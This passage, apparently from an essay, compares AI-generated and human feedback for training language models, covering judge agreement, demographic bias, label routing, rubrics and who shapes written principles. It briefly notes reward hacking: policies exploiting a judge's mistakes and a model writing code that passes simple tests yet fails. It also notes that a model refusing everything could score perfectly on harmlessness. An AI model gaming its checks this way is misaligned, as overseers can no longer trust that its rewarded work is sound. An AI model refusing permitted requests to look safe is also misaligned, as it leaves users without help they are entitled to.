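In direct comparisons, people chose the AI-trained policy's summaries 50% of the time and its helpful replies 52% of the time, so neither kind of feedback was clearly better. The harmlessness result is harder to interpret because evaluators rated each reply only as harmless or harmful, so a model that refused every request could have scored 100%.

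Even a poor judge produced good training data. The smallest version of PaLM 2 agreed with people on only 62.7% of summary pairs, compared with 78.0% for the largest. Yet people preferred the policy trained on the small judge's labels to the starting model 68% of the time, close to the 71% for the policy trained on the large judge's labels. Mistakes in different directions average out over thousands of comparisons, as they do with human evaluators.

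A judge's consistent leanings don't average out over many judgments. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) reports that people often describe human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias", and calls AI feedback the opposite. "Low-bias" understates the bias of evaluator pools that differ from the public, but the difference in noise matters. Suppose 60% of people prefer a frank answer about a failed exam and 40% prefer a gentle one. A thousand people's picks would split about 600 to 400. An AI judge that always picks the frank answer would produce a split of 1,000 to 0, and the reward model would learn a very large score gap instead of the small one that matches people's preferences. Using the judge's probabilities solves this only if they reflect how people would split, rather than how confident the judge is.

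The Google researchers also tried removing the reward model. During training, a judge assigned a probability to each rating from 1 to 10 for every new response, and the reward was the average rating weighted by those probabilities. If the judge gave 7 and 8 a 50% chance each, the response scored 7.5. Because the judge rated the current policy's responses, training didn't rely on comparisons that could become outdated as the policy changed. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time to those from a policy trained with a reward model and a judge of the same size. But the policy can still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

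Human evaluators can also guide a model judge with examples. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave model judges almost the same guidelines as its human annotators, along with up to eight labeled comparisons. But in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, adding eight examples to detailed instructions lowered PaLM 2's agreement with people on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8%.

### How closely model judges match people

When the question is specific, recent model judges agree with people almost as often as people agree with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people checked whether chatbot responses contained particular violations of a rubric, a written list of criteria. The model judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time, and they agreed with one another 88.9% of the time. For short stories, *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports corresponding rates of 89.9% and 91.6%.

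Expert judgments can be harder to match. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) compared OpenAI's models with user experience experts. GPT-5.4 was too lenient at first, with a kappa (agreement above chance) of 0.40. A one-sentence instruction to be more conservative raised it to 0.48. GPT-5.5 reached 0.591, while the experts' average agreement with one another was 0.724.

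The figures for short stories and user experience overstate how well the model judges do relative to people, because they measure a model's agreement with people's combined verdict but a person's agreement with other individuals. Suppose three people and a model each independently pick response A 80% of the time. Any two of the people will agree 68% of the time, but the model will agree with the majority of the three 74% of the time, although it judges exactly as they do.

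A judge with high average agreement can also agree more with some groups of people than with others. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, had 23 open models rate tweets for intimacy, Reddit comments for offensiveness and work emails for politeness. On the whole, the models' ratings were closest to those of white, college-educated annotators, and about equally close to men's and women's. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average gap between white and Black annotators was 0.047 for models trained to follow instructions. With five-point ratings, this gap is like moving about 19% of the model's probability by one point.

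In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) used the same datasets for offensiveness and politeness but found little cause for concern. They measured how often three models gave the same label as an individual annotator. The estimated rates for different groups were all between 46% and 55%. The models agreed slightly more with white annotators about offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white annotators about toxicity in another dataset.

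Part of the contradiction may come from how each study grouped people. Brown and colleagues put all non-white annotators in one group. Occhipinti and colleagues found that Black annotators rated comments as noticeably more offensive than average while Asian annotators were close to the average, so a combined group would hide some of the difference. Together, the studies suggest a modest lean toward white annotators, but only on some subjects. Neither study tested comparisons between chatbot responses. A modest lean could matter more in training, where a weak KL penalty enlarges small differences.

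A developer might try to correct a lean by telling the judge whose perspective to take. Occhipinti and colleagues found that this can make a model's ratings match that group's less closely, so one model playing many roles is a poor substitute for a varied pool of people. Telling an instruction-trained model to answer as a Black annotator moved its offensiveness ratings 0.074 further from Black annotators' actual ratings, on the same matching score. The models seemed to exaggerate or invent differences between groups. For example, women's offensiveness ratings were almost exactly average, but telling a model to answer as a woman raised its ratings by 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1.

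### Sending people only the hard items

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, mixing human and AI labels did no better than using human labels alone. Other methods choose which comparisons people see. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) first had GPT-4o label every pair of responses. They trained a reward model on those labels and sorted the pairs by how strongly its scores supported each label. They reversed the labels that the scores contradicted most strongly, without human review, and had people label the next most doubtful pairs. They then trained a new reward model on the human labels, each counted four times, and the AI labels that seemed reliable, and repeated the process.

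With human labels for 6% of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons (about 10,000 of 161,000), the reward model's accuracy reached 89.6%, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o alone. With human labels for 7% of OpenAI's summary comparisons (about 6,500 of 93,000), accuracy reached 88.0%, up from 78.8%.

These savings are less impressive than they look, because Xu and colleagues had altered many of the "human" labels. They trained a reward model on all the existing labels, then reversed the ones that didn't match its predictions, which were 25% of Anthropic's and 20% of OpenAI's. They used the resulting labels as the correct answers throughout. The 6% and 7% therefore show how few labels it takes to recover a pattern that a reward model had already learned from the full set.

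Xu and colleagues reversed the labels to remove human errors. Some were surely errors, but InstructGPT's evaluators disagreed with one another about 27% of the time, so many of the reversed labels may have been ordinary disagreement. A policy trained on the altered version of Anthropic's labels beat the starting model more often than one trained on the originals did (55.7% against 51.0%). However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the comparisons and was instructed to give the ranking that most people would give, so the test can't show whether the change served people in the minority.

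A system that routes items this way can miss minority views entirely. Suppose 85% of evaluators find a joke harmless, while the other 15%, mostly from the group it mocks, find it cruel. If GPT-4o labels the joke harmless and the reward model confidently agrees, no person will review it. If a member of the group had already labeled it cruel, the cleaning step would probably have reversed that label.

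In the 2025 talk *The Limits of Preferences*, Pyatkin presented a way to divide items between people and AI, and argued that evaluators often disagree because they hold different views rather than because someone made a mistake. A developer could train a router to predict such disagreement and send divisive items to several people from different groups. This might also catch many of the model's errors, since Brown and colleagues found that disagreement among people was by far the best predictor of a mismatch between a person and a model. It would use more human labels than the 6% in *RLTHF*, because each divisive item needs several.

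Routers in commercial use face the same problem. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a router for labeling products in online retail. It decides whether a model should answer directly, reason first or leave the item to a person. The router treats the human reviewer's answer as correct, although the paper acknowledges that reviewers can disagree about subjective rules. Replacing the reviewer with a panel of models may not add much. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) warns that models that seem different can be near copies of judges already on the panel.

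### Helping people judge

A model can help evaluators rather than replace them by writing critiques that show them where to look. This could save a lot of time on long tasks. An evaluator might need hours to compare two long programs, but only five minutes to check a claim that one line deletes the wrong file.

How much critiques help an evaluator depends on their quality. Bai and colleagues found that their largest model's critiques of its own answers were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. Revision still improved the answers, but it improved them nearly as much when the model skipped the critique. That test measured whether critiques helped a model, so it can't show how much they would help an evaluator.

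False alarms take time to check, and an evaluator in a hurry may believe them. Suppose 10 of 100 programs have a serious flaw, and a critic finds 8 of those flaws but also reports serious flaws in 27 of the 90 sound programs. Only 8 of its 35 warnings, or 23%, are correct. An evaluator who checks every warning does well, but one who trusts them all rejects 27 sound programs. A model's argument doesn't guarantee good judgments either, since the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' reading test had one to guide them and still did badly.

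Evaluators assisted by a critic still make the final choice, so their values matter, but the critic influences what they notice. If it reports only factual errors, an evaluator with little time may overlook that the response is condescending.

### Rubrics and automatic checks

A rubric breaks a judgment into parts. Suppose a response to a question about chest pain earns 5 points for telling the user when to call an ambulance, 3 for describing the possible causes correctly and 2 for avoiding jargon. A response that meets only the first and last criteria scores 7 out of 10, and reinforcement learning can use 0.7 as the reward. A person or a model still has to decide whether the response meets each criterion. Once people write the rubric, a model can apply it to as many responses as the developer likes.

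People may agree that a response meets a criterion without agreeing that the criterion is a good one. Two evaluators can both see that an answer about gun laws presents both sides, while disagreeing about whether it should have taken a stand instead. The high agreement in *EUDAIMONIA* is therefore about how to apply a rubric, not about what the rubric should contain. A rubric's criteria and weights reflect the values of the people who wrote it, and a rubric like CoVal's can include criteria that conflict.

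A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check. If the correct answer to a mathematics problem is 42, a program compares the model's final answer with 42 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs tests. Each check uses very few resources, so capacity is limited by the supply of problems with dependable answers or tests.

Verifiable rewards also avoid the bias against backtracking that models can learn from comparisons, because checking the final answer rewards whatever approach most often leads to correct answers. But the check rewards only what it measures, which is why Wen and colleagues' model learned to write programs that passed simple tests and still didn't work.

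A program can check the answer to a math problem, but not whether abortion is wrong. It could check whether a response mentions arguments on both sides, but only after someone had decided that a good response should and written that criterion into a rubric, which people could still dispute. Rubrics can therefore cover contested values, but verifiable rewards cannot. Many tasks need both rubrics and verifiable rewards. For example, tests can show that a program works, but people may still disagree about whether its code is easy to read.

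### What developers say they use

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) draws a similar distinction. It says that intelligence can often substitute for detailed rules where success is objective, as in mathematics, but that intelligence alone can't determine which tradeoffs to make between values. OpenAI gives this as one reason for keeping a written Model Spec, which includes firm limits, defaults that users can change, and rubrics for unclear cases.

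OpenAI says no single method teaches all the behavior in the Spec, because following instructions, respecting safety limits, expressing uncertainty and having a suitable personality often require different techniques. OpenAI doesn't say in this account how much of its training relies on human feedback, AI feedback or automatic checks. It acknowledges that its models don't fully follow the Spec, partly because training can lag behind changes to the document or generalize in unintended ways.

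Anthropic has said more about how it uses its constitution in training. An earlier account, *Claude's Constitution*, describes the same two stages that Bai and colleagues used. But chat-based RLHF data still dominated Claude 4's alignment training, and the company's description of Claude Sonnet 5.5 does not specify the mix. Outsiders can tell that both companies use written principles, but not how far these have replaced human evaluators.

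### Who gains influence

Written principles can give the few people who write them a great deal of influence. Bai and colleagues chose one of their 16 principles at random for each comparison, so each principle applied to about 11,400 comparisons, and anyone who rewrote it could change the standard for all of them. By contrast, InstructGPT's 40 contractors each supplied about 2.5% of the rankings on average and couldn't change anyone else's.

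But evaluators never had as much influence as their number suggests. Developers chose them, told them what to value and could discard their work, so the people who wrote the instructions already had considerable power. Bai and colleagues also point out that a developer can't avoid choosing some principles, even if those principles stay hidden. AI feedback replaces the evaluators' remaining discretion with the feedback model's own tendencies.

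OpenAI says that dozens of people have contributed text to the Model Spec, that any employee can propose changes, and that a broad group from across the company approves the final version. There are at least as many contributors as there were contractors judging responses for InstructGPT, but the contributors all work for OpenAI. The contractors came from several countries and had less reason to share the company's outlook.

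The best argument for written rules is that outsiders can read and dispute them. Bai and colleagues note that RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human labels, which often remain private, and that nobody could feasibly summarize their combined effect even if they were public. The Model Spec, by contrast, includes an example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved response starts writing the plan, and the rejected one first raises ethical questions. Someone who thinks the assistant should raise those questions can point to the example and argue for changing it. OpenAI says public feedback has led to many changes to the spec. A developer can also ask the public to write or vote on rules, as the collective constitution project did.

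People can object to a published rule, but the company still has the authority to decide which objections to accept. The rule's wording also doesn't show how a model will interpret it. Two developers could adopt the same sentence about respecting religious beliefs, use different feedback models and end up with assistants that treat a joke about religion differently. For people to challenge the rules effectively, a developer would also have to publish the feedback model's choices on disputed prompts, so that people could compare those choices with their own.

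Human comparisons preserve disagreement that an agreed rule can lose. If a dataset records who made each choice, as PRISM does, researchers can later find the people who disagreed and train a model on their judgments. Nobody can recover the minority's view from the text of a rule if the committee that wrote it kept no record of the objections.
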